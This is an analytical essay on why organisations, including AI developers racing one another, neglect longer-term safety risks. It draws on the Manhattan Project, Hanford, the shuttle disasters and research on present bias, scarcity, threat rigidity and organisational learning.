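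The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, at the far end of the committee's range. In a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton finds that the Soviet test came almost four years earlier than officials expected. Ord cites estimates that spying inside the Manhattan Project saved the Soviets one or two years. The Americans had therefore underestimated the Soviets after overestimating their previous rival, and their own work had helped the Soviets catch up.

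In the late 1950s American intelligence overestimated again, forecasting several hundred Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and the country hurried to build its own. A new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. Belfield and Ruhl, in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, use such cases to warn against what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up that doesn't fit the state's real security situation. The warning is useful, but the surprise of 1949 shows that it would also be a mistake to doubt every claim of a race.

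The bomb-makers put safety ahead of the race at least once. In the summer of 1942, with fear of Germany at its height, Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. The physicists immediately did further calculations and satisfied themselves that such a reaction couldn't happen. Secrecy kept outsiders from checking the work, and Ord doubts it was reliable enough for such a risk. For a 1954 bomb test, Los Alamos scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they predicted.

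### Waste at Hanford

A quick calculation could deal with Teller's worry, but radioactive waste needed years of money and attention. The project made its plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, where the government built reactors and chemical plants at wartime speed. Extracting plutonium from the used fuel left large volumes of radioactive liquid. The operators put it into underground tanks meant to be temporary, which was a defensible way to save time in 1944.

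Hanford went on making plutonium for four decades, most of it for the competition with the Soviet Union, and managers repeatedly put production ahead of a permanent solution for the waste. The site accumulated about 56 million gallons of waste in 177 tanks, dozens of which have leaked or probably have. The US Department of Energy's 2025 life-cycle report on Hanford estimates that the remaining clean-up of the whole site will cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. It would be unfair to blame all of that on the wartime decision, because later managers had years without a world war in which to revise it. But they faced a new rival, and so always had a reason to put production first.

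### Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic changed a safety promise because of its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing dangerous models, had committed it to pausing development if safeguards didn't keep up with the models. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Futures Garden's *The AI Race*, an essay critical of the change, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

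The leader behaves similarly in the race model when all capabilities are public, adopting only as much safety as its lead allows. The case for the change assumes that rivals will not stop, that a company pausing alone gives them the lead, and that it is better for a careful company to be in front.

The claim that rivals will not stop can be self-fulfilling, because every company can give Kaplan's reason and cite the others as proof. The Manhattan Project also shows that people can go on believing in a race long after a rival has left it. Anthropic's defenders can reply that AI companies sell their models openly, so nobody has to guess whether they are still building them. That answers the comparison with Germany, but it doesn't show what rivals would do if a leading company stopped. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 for its own safety reasons, which suggests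 that rivals can stop at least briefly.

Whether a company that pauses alone loses its lead depends on the length of both the pause and the lead. A company eight months ahead could pause for six and still be in front. But the old promise had no time limit, since the pause would have lasted until the safeguards were good enough, and no one can predict how long that takes. Leads may also be short. Judging by wartime espionage, Ord expects the key ideas behind a breakthrough to reach rivals within roughly two months to two years, even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. This makes the premise fairly convincing, but it also weakens the case for getting ahead in order to be careful later, because a short lead leaves almost no time for safety work. Ord concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside capabilities work.

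The last premise, that a careful leader is better, is the hardest to judge, as an invented example shows. Suppose a careful company would have a 95% chance of a safe outcome if it took its time, but only 85% in a race. Its rival would have an 80% chance without competition and 70% with it. If the careful company drops out, the rival wins and the chance of a safe outcome is 80%. If it stays in and wins half the time, the chance is the average of 85% and 70%, or 77.5%, so competing makes a safe outcome slightly less likely.

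The reply is that other companies would put competitive pressure on the rival anyway. In that case the rival reaches only 0.70 whether or not the careful company takes part, and staying in raises the chance of a safe outcome from 70% to 77.5%. With several strong developers in the market, this is probably closer to the truth, because one company's withdrawal would remove only part of the competition the others face.

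But the same reasoning also supports the next cut. At a safety level of 0.75, the careful company is still safer than a rival at 0.70, so it should stay in, and the argument gives it no reason to stop cutting until it is as careless as the rival. A promise to pause sets a minimum that doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Version 3.0 relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which may let outsiders notice if standards slip but don't oblige the company to pause.

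### Slowing down together

If every developer would prefer a slower race but none will slow down alone, the natural remedy is an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries, merge, or agree to take more precautions than competition would allow. The Manhattan Project offers precedents for some of these steps. Britain and the United States effectively merged their bomb programmes, and Ord doubts that the Americans would have finished during the war without British help. But the British scientists who came to Los Alamos included Klaus Fuchs, who passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviets.

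An agreement can also fail because one party refuses. In 1939 Szilard tried to stop physicists from publishing evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi disagreed but accepted a majority vote among the three scientists who met in New York. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and after that nobody could contain the news. Five years later Niels Bohr proposed preventing an arms race by bringing the Soviet Union in as a partner before anyone used the bomb. He persuaded President Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the plan. Ord points out that they had little to lose by it, since Soviet spies already had access to the technology.

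In July 2026 a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* argued for coordination in AI, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei proposed three steps: putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take on its own. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posted that "Dario is right". Neither man promised to slow down by any particular amount.

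Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company that delays alone takes the risk that Kaplan described. President Trump was more hostile, and Axios reported his view in its headline, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On September 29 he nevertheless signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and none of those measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

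A pacing agreement would also need a way for each company to check that the others were keeping to it. In the race model, knowing more about rivals' capabilities usually makes things worse, but the teams in that model have no agreement to verify. An auditor could perhaps confirm that companies were complying without revealing how close behind they were. The companies would also have to accept less than complete proof, which Groves refused to do in 1944. Governments have barely begun this work. On September 25, 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November.

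## How urgency, scarcity and threat narrow decisions

Company leaders can give competition as a reason for cutting safety work, but they may also neglect longer-term risks without deciding to, because of how people respond to delay, deadlines, shortages and danger. Psychologists and economists describe four such responses: present bias, the mere urgency effect, tunnelling and threat rigidity. All four can lead people to favour present threats, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different triggers and need different remedies. The quality of the evidence for them also varies a lot.

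### Present bias

*Present bias* is an extra discount on everything that doesn't happen now, on top of the ordinary discount for each period of delay. In the standard formula, a benefit x that arrives t periods from now is worth βδᵗx, where δ is the ordinary discount factor for one period and β is the extra one. An immediate benefit keeps its full value. A person with a β below 1 is present-biased. Ordinary discounting alone doesn't make someone present-biased. A manager might value a benefit 2% less for every quarter she has to wait, perhaps because the company could change course in the meantime, but she would still rank two projects the same way as their dates came closer.

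Suppose a company can use a team to prevent 10 units of harm now or 12 units a year from now. With δ at 0.98 per quarter and no present bias, the later benefit is worth about 11.1, so the leaders choose the longer-term project. With β at 0.8, it is worth only about 8.9, so they choose the immediate one. But if they are planning next year's work, both benefits lie in the future and β lowers the value of both, to about 7.4 and 8.2, so they plan the longer-term project. When the year arrives, the same leaders cancel it, a reversal that ordinary impatience would not produce.

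Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, gathered 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. The experiments asked people to divide something, usually money or work, between an earlier and a later date. People were present-biased on average, but β was only a little below 1. Results differed widely between studies, and researchers seem to have over-reported the bias somewhat. With β at 0.95, the later project in the example is worth 10.5 and the reversal disappears. Present bias of roughly average size would therefore change a choice only when the options are close in value.

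### The mere urgency effect

Doing urgent tasks first is often sensible. Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018), in *The Mere Urgency Effect*, give several reasons: important tasks tend to be harder and further from completion, urgent ones pay off sooner and more certainly, and people may plan to do the important task afterwards. The *mere urgency effect* is the tendency to choose a task because its time window is short, even when none of these reasons applies and another task is better.

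A Washington Post report republished by ScienceAlert describes one of the five experiments. The researchers offered 124 people in a laboratory a choice between two product reviews, one earning three chocolates and the other five. When neither had a special deadline, almost everyone chose five. Another group heard that the three-chocolate review had to be finished within 10 minutes and the five-chocolate one within 24 hours, and 31% of them chose three. A marketing newsletter, Why We Buy's *Mere Urgency Effect*, reports that 13% chose three without the deadline, which would mean that the deadline changed the choice of about one person in six. The review took about three minutes, according to Government Executive (2018), so the short deadline didn't limit anybody, and those who chose it gave up two chocolates for no benefit.

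This differs from present bias because the person gains nothing by acting sooner. The researchers think that a short deadline draws attention away from the payoff and towards the time, especially in people who feel busy (Medical Xpress, 2018). Consistent with this explanation, a well-timed reminder of what the less urgent task was worth led participants to choose it.

Most participants chose correctly even with the deadline, and two chocolates are easy to forget. Wu (2024), in *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, found an error in the opposite direction. Her participants played a game in which they ordered tasks, each with a deadline and a stated point value, to earn as many points as possible. Those who could plan the whole order in advance came close to the best possible score, but those who chose as they went along gave too much weight to points and too little to deadlines.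 The results may be compatible, because Wu's players worked with point values throughout, much like Zhu's participants after a reminder. But they count against the idea that people always favour urgent tasks, and Wu's players leaned further towards importance when it conflicted more with urgency.

### Tunnelling under scarcity

*Tunnelling* means that people who are short of something concentrate on managing the shortage and therefore overlook other information that would help them. A diner with little money who studies the prices is tunnelling only if she misses something useful as a result. *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* (2026) separately sets out another claim from the wider theory of scarcity, that scarcity uses up mental capacity and so makes people discount the future more. Shortage would then cause present bias even without tunnelling.

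The main evidence comes from five experiments published in 2012. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir later repeated them with much larger samples in *An exercise in self-replication*. In the best known, 68 people played a video game, shooting at targets for points that raised their chance of winning a prize. "Poor" players had 30 shots, 3 for each level, and "rich" players had 150, 15 for each level. The poor took longer to aim, and among players who couldn't borrow shots, they scored 2.31 points a shot while the rich scored 1.67. Other players could borrow from later levels, losing two later shots for each one borrowed. The poor borrowed 24% of their budget and the rich 2%, and being able to borrow lowered the scores of the poor. Shah and colleagues concluded that scarcity had fixed players' attention on the current level at the expense of later ones. An understaffed safety team that keeps taking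 time from next year's work would be doing something similar.

A rerun of all five experiments, most with about 1,000 people each, gave the same result for 9 of the 13 original analyses, a much weaker one for 2, and failed to reproduce the other 2. One of those two failures concerned the link between poor players' focus and their neglect of the future. In the original data, poor players who aimed for longer on a level also borrowed more, but this link vanished in the larger sample.

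tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, accept that the poor played differently but blame the rules of the game. The first shot on a level earned about 2.8 points because all the targets were still there, the third earned 1.8, and a rich player's fifteenth earned only 0.7. On the first three shots, which both groups could take, they scored about the same. The poor also had far more occasions to borrow. They ran out of shots with targets left on 45% of levels, compared with 2% for the rich. When the occasion came, the poor borrowed 69% of the time and the rich always did.

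They then ran a new version that gave every player ten chances to give up shots now for insurance against a later loss. Eight of the policies were worth buying, and poor players bought an average of 4.7 of them, compared with 4.9 for rich players. Poor players were also less likely to buy the two bad policies. Defenders of tunnelling could reply that players can't easily overlook an offer put in front of them, whereas a manager has to look for longer-term risks. But tho Pesch and colleagues object that the theory doesn't clearly define what lies inside the tunnel, so its supporters can explain any result afterwards.

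Research building on the 2012 experiments has also replicated poorly. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research* (2021), O’Donnell, Dev and colleagues selected 20 studies that cited the 2012 paper and repeated them online with samples 2.5 times the original size. Only four gave statistically significant results, and six effects were in the opposite direction to the original. In a 2022 correction, the team acknowledged that two of the 20 original effects had not been significant and withdrew one replication because its materials didn't match the original's. The success rate is therefore a little higher than four in 20, but still low. Shah and three co-authors disputed the audit in a letter, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023).

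Most of the successes involved people under financial constraint making financial choices. In one experiment, by Bickel and colleagues (2016), a sudden loss of income shortened the period over which people valued money. *Tunneling, cognitive load and time orientation and their relations with dietary behavior*, a review of scarcity research, describes a similar result from 120 people with obesity, who discounted later money more steeply after reading a story about losing income. Scarcity may therefore shift choices towards the present by making people less patient, even if the tunnelling theory is wrong. It may also shift priorities without changing how anyone thinks. A team of three has to take time from its longer-term work whenever something breaks, which a team of fifteen rarely has to do. In that case the remedy is more staff, and teaching the three to pay attention to the future would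 achieve little.

### Threat rigidity

In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed a theory of how groups and whole organisations, as well as individuals, respond to threat. A group that feels threatened takes in less information and relies more on what it already believes, while fewer and more senior people make the decisions. As a result, the group falls back on the responses it knows best, a pattern called *threat rigidity*. Staw and colleagues based the theory on earlier research into people under stress and groups and companies in crisis, so the paper has no sample or effect size of its own.

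Later tests have supported only parts of the theory. In *Group Decision Making under Threat*, Gladstein and Reilly (1985) had groups run companies in a business simulation. Groups under threat restricted the information they used but didn't centralise control. In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) found that under stress even higher-status members became more willing to accept information from others, which is nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts.

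Clark Gilbert's field study of how newspapers responded to digital media, *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), helps to explain the mixed results. A strong sense of threat led newspapers to invest in the new business, which they had been slow to do before. But it also made them stick more rigidly to their old ways of working, and they ran the online business much like a printed paper. Similarly, an organisation frightened by an accident might raise its safety budget sharply but spend the money on more of the checks that had just failed.

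### From individuals to organisations

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online workers playing for small rewards. The economist Glenn Harrison complained in Science News' *Too little money, too much borrowing* that even the "poor" players in the scarcity games were probably fairly well off. An AI company or a government ministry is even less like a student choosing chocolates, because it has annual budgets, written targets, and specialists who work only on a risk that may be years away.

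Budgets and specialists could correct individuals' errors. A budget forces people to plan ahead, and Wu's players did much better when they could plan ahead. It also fixes next year's spending while both the immediate and the longer-term dangers are still in the future, so present bias has less effect on it. Specialists in longer-term risks don't have to answer the day's complaints, and they can remind a committee of the value of their work.

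But a budget protects longer-term work only if leaders keep to it. The few people who can overrule it are also among the busiest in the organisation, and in Zhu's surveys people who felt especially busy were much more likely to choose the urgent task. Workplaces also create false urgency. Giurge and Bohns (2021), in *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!*, found that people overestimate how quickly senders expect a reply to non-urgent work emails, so staff can treat a chief executive's casual question as if it had a deadline.

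Some of the best evidence from organisations comes from *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), which surveyed 401 financial executives. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this lost some value. Even with budgets and committees to support them, most of these senior specialists would give up later benefits to meet a quarterly deadline.

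The survey doesn't show that the executives were biased. An executive with ordinary patience may cut maintenance because investors will punish a missed target and she will have left before the machinery fails. Her incentives produce the same choice as present bias would, and reminding her of the long-term payoff won't change it. Organisations do favour the near term under pressure, but the evidence that these four mechanisms are the cause is much weaker. Gilbert's newspapers are fairly good evidence for part of threat rigidity, and tunnelling has the least support.

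### One meeting, four predictions

An imaginary meeting shows how the mechanisms would differ in practice. The leaders of an AI developer must assign a team of 20 engineers for the coming month. The company is short of computing power, and a week ago an intruder broke into its systems using a method no one there had seen before. Staff have estimated how much harm each possible job would prevent.

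- Repairing a fault that is hurting users today would prevent 10 units of harm.
- Finding ways to run the existing safety tests on fewer chips would prevent 5.
- Extending the filter that stopped the previous intruder would prevent 3, because it does little against the new method.
- Answering a partner's safety questionnaire by Friday would prevent 2, and the partner wouldn't mind waiting a month.
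- Building tests for a much more capable model would prevent 12, all of it a year from now.

At the ordinary discount rate of 2% a quarter, the tests for the new model are worth 11.1, so they are the best use of the team. The table shows the choice each mechanism predicts instead.

| Mechanism | What the leaders choose | What would change their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias, β = 0.8 | Repairing the current fault | Assigning the team a year in advance |
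| Mere urgency | The questionnaire | Dropping the Friday deadline, or reading out the estimates |
| Tunnelling | Saving chips | More computing power |
| Threat rigidity | Extending the old filter | Hearing from the staff who studied the new break-in |

Present-biased leaders still prefer the repair after reading the estimates, so repeating them won't help. Leaders swayed by mere urgency would admit, if asked, that the questionnaire matters least. Under tunnelling, leaders spend the meeting on chips and never properly consider the new model. Under threat rigidity, the chief executive and the head of security decide between themselves, without anyone present who understands the new break-in.

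An outsider who knows only that the leaders chose the repair over the new tests can't tell which mechanism, if any, was at work. The repair ranks second, but it is still a reasonable choice. The leaders might doubt the figure of 12, since estimates of distant harm are usually less certain than counts of people already hurt, and a modest correction would put the repair first.

### When a narrow focus is right

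During a real emergency, people should drop most other work. If intruders are copying a model's weights, it would be foolish to spend hours discussing next year's research. Central control can also help, because someone has to decide quickly which systems to shut down. Staw and colleagues themselves thought a rigid response could help an organisation facing a familiar threat, because its habits would suit the problem. They expected it to do harm when the situation had changed too much for those habits to work.

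Scarcity may also have benefits. In *Scarcity Frames Value*, Shah and colleagues reported that people short of money were less easily swayed by how a choice was presented. FORRT's public record of attempts to repeat the study, also titled *Scarcity Frames Value*, lists one failure and one success.

A large transfer of staff, as in the earlier example of 100 safety staff, is therefore weak evidence of bias. It doesn't show whether the organisation was responding to the stakes or only to the trigger. The clearest evidence would come from cases with a trigger but low stakes, or high stakes but no trigger. If leaders reassign as many people for a trivial task due on Friday as for a serious one due the same day, they are responding to the deadline. They are probably doing the same if they leave a serious danger alone until someone attaches a date to it.

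A single decision offers fewer clues. One is whether a week's delay would matter. It would let a spreading intrusion do more damage but make no difference to the questionnaire. Leaders with a justified focus should also be able to name the work they have put aside and say roughly how much harm the delay will do. If they have never considered this, they may still have made the right choice, but only by luck. Another clue is how they handle unwelcome news. A small emergency team that keeps asking specialists whether its first diagnosis was right has centralised its decisions without restricting the information it receives.

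Each of these checks depends on someone judging the stakes fairly, and fear can distort that judgement too. Leaders shaken by an incident may overrate its danger and underrate everything else, as the idea of a finite pool of worry suggests, while a near miss may reassure them when it should alarm them. Estimates made before the incident, or by people it didn't affect, are a better guide. Another test is whether the borrowed staff go back once the emergency is over, since checking this doesn't require estimating the original danger.

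## Why organisations learn from frequent failures and miss rare ones

Even patient leaders can neglect a longer-term risk, because organisations learn from results, and some kinds of work produce results much sooner than others. A crew that repairs a leaking valve knows within the hour whether the repair held. But if a crew cuts the chance of an explosion from 1 in 50 a year to 1 in 500, there will most likely be no explosion either way, so managers can't tell whether the work achieved anything. If they keep giving more effort to whatever has visibly worked, effort will shift towards repairing valves without anyone deciding that explosions matter less.

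### Exploration and exploitation

March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) is the classic account of this process. It distinguishes *exploitation*, which is refining and using what an organisation already knows, from *exploration*, which is searching for new possibilities. The two compete for scarce resources. An organisation that only explores collects half-developed ideas, while one that only exploits gets stuck with methods that are merely good enough.

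Exploitation usually brings benefits sooner and more certainly than exploration, and closer to the people who did the work, so they learn its value quickly and accurately. Practice makes them better at it, which increases the benefits, and each gain in skill makes an unfamiliar alternative look worse by comparison. An organisation can become so good at an inferior method that it never gives a better one a fair trial. This can happen even if nobody discounts the future, because people respond sensibly to the evidence they have, and most of that evidence comes from exploitation.

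Some present threats, such as a new kind of break-in, call for exploration, and some longer-term risks can be reduced by exploitation, through familiar work such as replacing pipework that will fail in a decade. But research on a danger that nobody has yet encountered has all the disadvantages March describes.

His best-known simulation models a related problem, how an organisation and its members learn from each other. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Fifty people start with random beliefs about these facts, and the organisation's official beliefs start blank. In each period, people who disagree with an official belief adopt it with probability p₁, and the official beliefs move towards those of the better-informed people at a rate that depends on p₂. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, though some may be false. The organisation ends up knowing most when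 p₁ is low and p₂ is high, because slow adoption of the official beliefs preserves the disagreements the organisation can learn from.

March then gave each fact in the simulated world a 2% chance of flipping in each period. With a fixed workforce, the official beliefs improved for a while and then worsened until they were no better than chance. Replacing about 10% of the people in each period prevented the decline, although the recruits knew less on average than those they replaced. The model suggests that an organisation whose staff all agree can fail to notice that a danger has changed, but it doesn't test the claim about feedback, because nobody in it observes reality directly.

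March also considered how learning affects competition. Experience tends to make performance better on average and more predictable. In his model, only the average matters against a single rival, but coming first among many takes an unusually good result, so predictability becomes a handicap and taking risks can help. A company with many competitors may therefore have a commercial reason to keep the variability that its safety staff want to remove because it can produce the worst results.

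Fang and Levinthal (2012), however, find that exploitation performs worse in problems with several stages, and that exploration does well if people can recognise signs of value at the intermediate steps. A longer-term safety programme is easier to defend if it produces such signs, for example a test that catches a fault in today's systems.

### The myopia of learning

In *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) describe how learning from experience leads organisations to overlook distant times, distant places and failures.

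Organisations overlook the distant future because they become skilled at what they do now. To prepare for it, they have to build up knowledge before they know what will be useful, because once they know, it may be too late to acquire it. They also overlook distant places, meaning parts of the system outside a unit's own view. When junior staff solve a problem locally, their superiors feel less pressure to change the policy that caused it. For example, if a night shift learns to work around a faulty gauge, the plant keeps running and managers don't hear about the problem. The same thing happens between organisations. Everyone can copy a successful discovery, but the organisation that looked for it bears the cost alone, so each would rather wait for another to look.

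As people learn a job, they fail less often and become more confident than their skill justifies. Organisations then promote those who have succeeded, some of whom were lucky, so senior people have seen less failure than they should expect in future. The problem is worst with very rare events. Levinthal and March think experience probably makes nuclear safety engineers overconfident, because almost every day of their careers confirms that the plant is safe.

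A good safety record can be weak evidence that the risk is low. If a spacecraft has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is still 79%. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, 24 safe flights are almost certain. Such a record should therefore raise the odds of the lower risk over the higher one by a factor of only about 1.3. NASA, the American space agency, completed 24 space shuttle missions before losing *Challenger* and 87 more before losing *Columbia*. Even 87 safe flights in a row had a 42% chance of happening at a risk of 1 in 100.

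Levinthal and March also describe an opposite error, the *failure trap*, in which an organisation drops each new idea before it has had time to work and tries another, which also fails. A company that starts a new safety programme after every incident may be caught in this trap. But Levinthal and March think organisations more often err by letting exploitation drive out exploration.

### The capability trap

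Experience can also mislead managers about problems that happen every day. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied more than a dozen improvement efforts in industries from oil to electronics. They found many organisations in a *capability trap*, a cycle in which people take time from prevention to deal with today's failures, which makes failures more common and leaves even less time for prevention.

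An organisation's output depends on how many hours people work and how much they achieve per hour, which is its capability. Capability declines unless people spend time on maintenance, training and improvement. When output falls below target, managers press staff to produce more. At first staff cut their breaks and stay late. Once they have no hours left to add, they skip maintenance and training. Output rises immediately, because capability takes months to decline. When it does decline, output falls further below target than before, and managers press harder. Improvement can also reinforce itself, because better capability frees time for further improvement.

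In an invented example, each member of a team works 40 hours a week, 32 on production and 8 on improvement. Capability starts at 1 unit per hour and loses 5% each month, which 8 hours of improvement a week exactly offset. Managers raise each person's weekly target from 32 units to 34 for three months, then return it to 32, and the team spends whatever time is left on improvement.

| Month | Weekly target | Capability | Production hours | Improvement hours | Output |
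|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 1.00 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.96 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 32.0 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.92 | 34.8 | 5.2 | 32.0 |
| 12 | 32 | 0.85 | 37.7 | 2.3 | 32.0 |
| 14 | 32 | 0.78 | 40.0 | 0 | 31.4 |

The team hits every target for 13 months, then misses its ordinary target in month 14, even though it has stopped all improvement work. The decline continued after the emergency ended because by month 4 the team needed more than 7 hours of improvement work to hold its position and had only 6.5. If managers had set aside 10 hours a week for improvement from month 4, output would have dropped to 28.7 at first and passed 32 in month 14, just as the team without those hours began to fail. Until then, anyone comparing the two teams' output would have preferred the declining one.

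Managers caught in the trap tend to overestimate how much harder people work under pressure. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers want six more productive hours a week from each person and apply pressure. Staff find two hours by working harder and four by skipping training and improvement. The managers see the six-hour gain but not its source, so they conclude that staff had been slacking and overestimate the effect of pressure on effort by a factor of three. When performance falls months later, they apply more pressure. They also promote the people who rescue failing projects, because nobody notices the people whose projects never needed rescuing.

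Du Pont, the chemicals company, found in 1991 that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10 to 15% less of the time. A team there built a game in which staff ran a simulated plant and saw costs rise before they fell. In plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while they rose by 7% in 23 comparable plants. At the oil company BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, a similar programme raised maintenance costs by 30% in the first six months. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell by three-quarters.

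These results make the mechanism credible, but the plants did not adopt the programme at random, and the Lima figures come largely from people who took part in it. Lima's staff also had an unusual incentive, because BP had announced that it would close the refinery. The theory explains pump failures better than explosions. When pumps fail, managers eventually notice the neglect, even if they blame the wrong cause, but a plant can neglect explosion prevention for many years before an explosion happens.

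### Normalization of deviance and drift

There may still be warnings during those quiet years. *Normalization of deviance* occurs when people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her study of the *Challenger* accident. People who normalize a deviation see it, discuss it and conclude that it is acceptable, often by following the official procedure, whereas ordinary rule-breakers knowingly break a rule, perhaps to save time. Punishing rule-breakers therefore does little to prevent normalization.

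Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described another route to disaster in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as taking place within three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the first goes broke, one that crosses the second gives its staff more work than they can bear, and one that crosses the third has an accident. Managers cut costs to stay away from the economic boundary, and staff find easier ways to do things to stay away from the workload boundary. Both pressures move everyday practice towards the accident boundary, which is the hardest to see.

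This drift can happen without anyone noticing and accepting a deviation. A maintenance crew may find a quicker inspection routine that works well, without knowing that another department has stopped making the checks that would have caught what the new routine misses. Each change is reasonable on its own. Rasmussen's remedy was to make the accident boundary visible and train people to work near it. But a crew that has normalized a deviation needs someone to reopen a decision it considers settled.

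### *Challenger* and *Columbia*

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that a rubber O-ring was supposed to seal. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), O-rings had eroded on earlier flights, which the design didn't allow for, but NASA and the manufacturer came to treat the erosion as an acceptable risk. Launches continued while engineers worked on a permanent fix. The presidential commission on the accident found that a rising flight rate had led NASA to concentrate its resources on near-term problems.

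The night before the launch, the manufacturer's engineers recommended a delay because the forecast was colder than anything in their experience. In a conference call between 34 people, managers weighed this advice against years of reviews that had declared the joint safe. The engineers couldn't prove that cold was dangerous, partly because nobody had paid for the tests, and the launch went ahead. Normalization had affected the evidence as well as managers' judgement, because NASA had classed the problem as minor and so had spent little on studying it.

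*Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and managers saw it as a maintenance matter that lengthened the time between launches. After a large piece came off in October 2002, they set a deadline for corrective action that fell after the next flight, then postponed it until after *Columbia*'s. Normalization and rule-breaking are hard to separate here, because the Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that NASA hadn't followed its own rules on foam.

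The delay came at a time of intense schedule pressure. NASA had promised to launch a key part of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004. The date was realistic when planners chose it in 2001, but technical problems used up the spare time, and meeting it eventually meant flying ten missions in less than 16 months. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Typically, more than half the slides in the programme managers' monthly briefings to the head of NASA dealt with the days of margin left. Staff recovered lost time by reducing some tests and doing more tasks in parallel. The shuttle budget had also lost 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade.

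Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quotes the board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager denied this pressure existed and every worker reported a lot of it. The board believed the workers. The managers may not have been lying, because people who set a deadline don't see every shortcut that others take to meet it, as Repenning and Sterman had found in factories.

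Foam could have destroyed any shuttle flight, so it was a present threat, but NASA's managers had classed it as a repair for later. They did not knowingly risk a later disaster to meet a launch date. They gave time and money to the problems they had classed as serious, as a sensible priority system should. The system failed because they had judged which problems were serious by the history of safe landings.

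### Near misses and fading attention

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Organisations should be able to learn from near misses, since they reveal a danger without the deaths. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people recognise that danger. They described a project manager who, short of time, skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft. His decisions were the same in all three versions of the story. In one the mission succeeded, in another a design flaw caused trouble but luck saved the mission, and in the third the flaw destroyed it. Participants, who included NASA staff, rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

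In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a dust storm that might wreck it. Everyone received the same estimate of the danger. Those who also heard that rovers had come through earlier storms undamaged were more likely to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made the danger feel smaller even when people knew the odds. Because the participants already had the probability, they could learn little about the next storm from earlier escapes. In real operations, some of this shift could be sensible, because an engineer should doubt a risk estimate when the predicted damage repeatedly fails to occur.

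In later work with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people became more cautious after a near miss if the description stressed how close the disaster had come. An organisation can therefore record each near miss as a failure that stopped short of disaster by luck, and estimate what would have happened without that luck.

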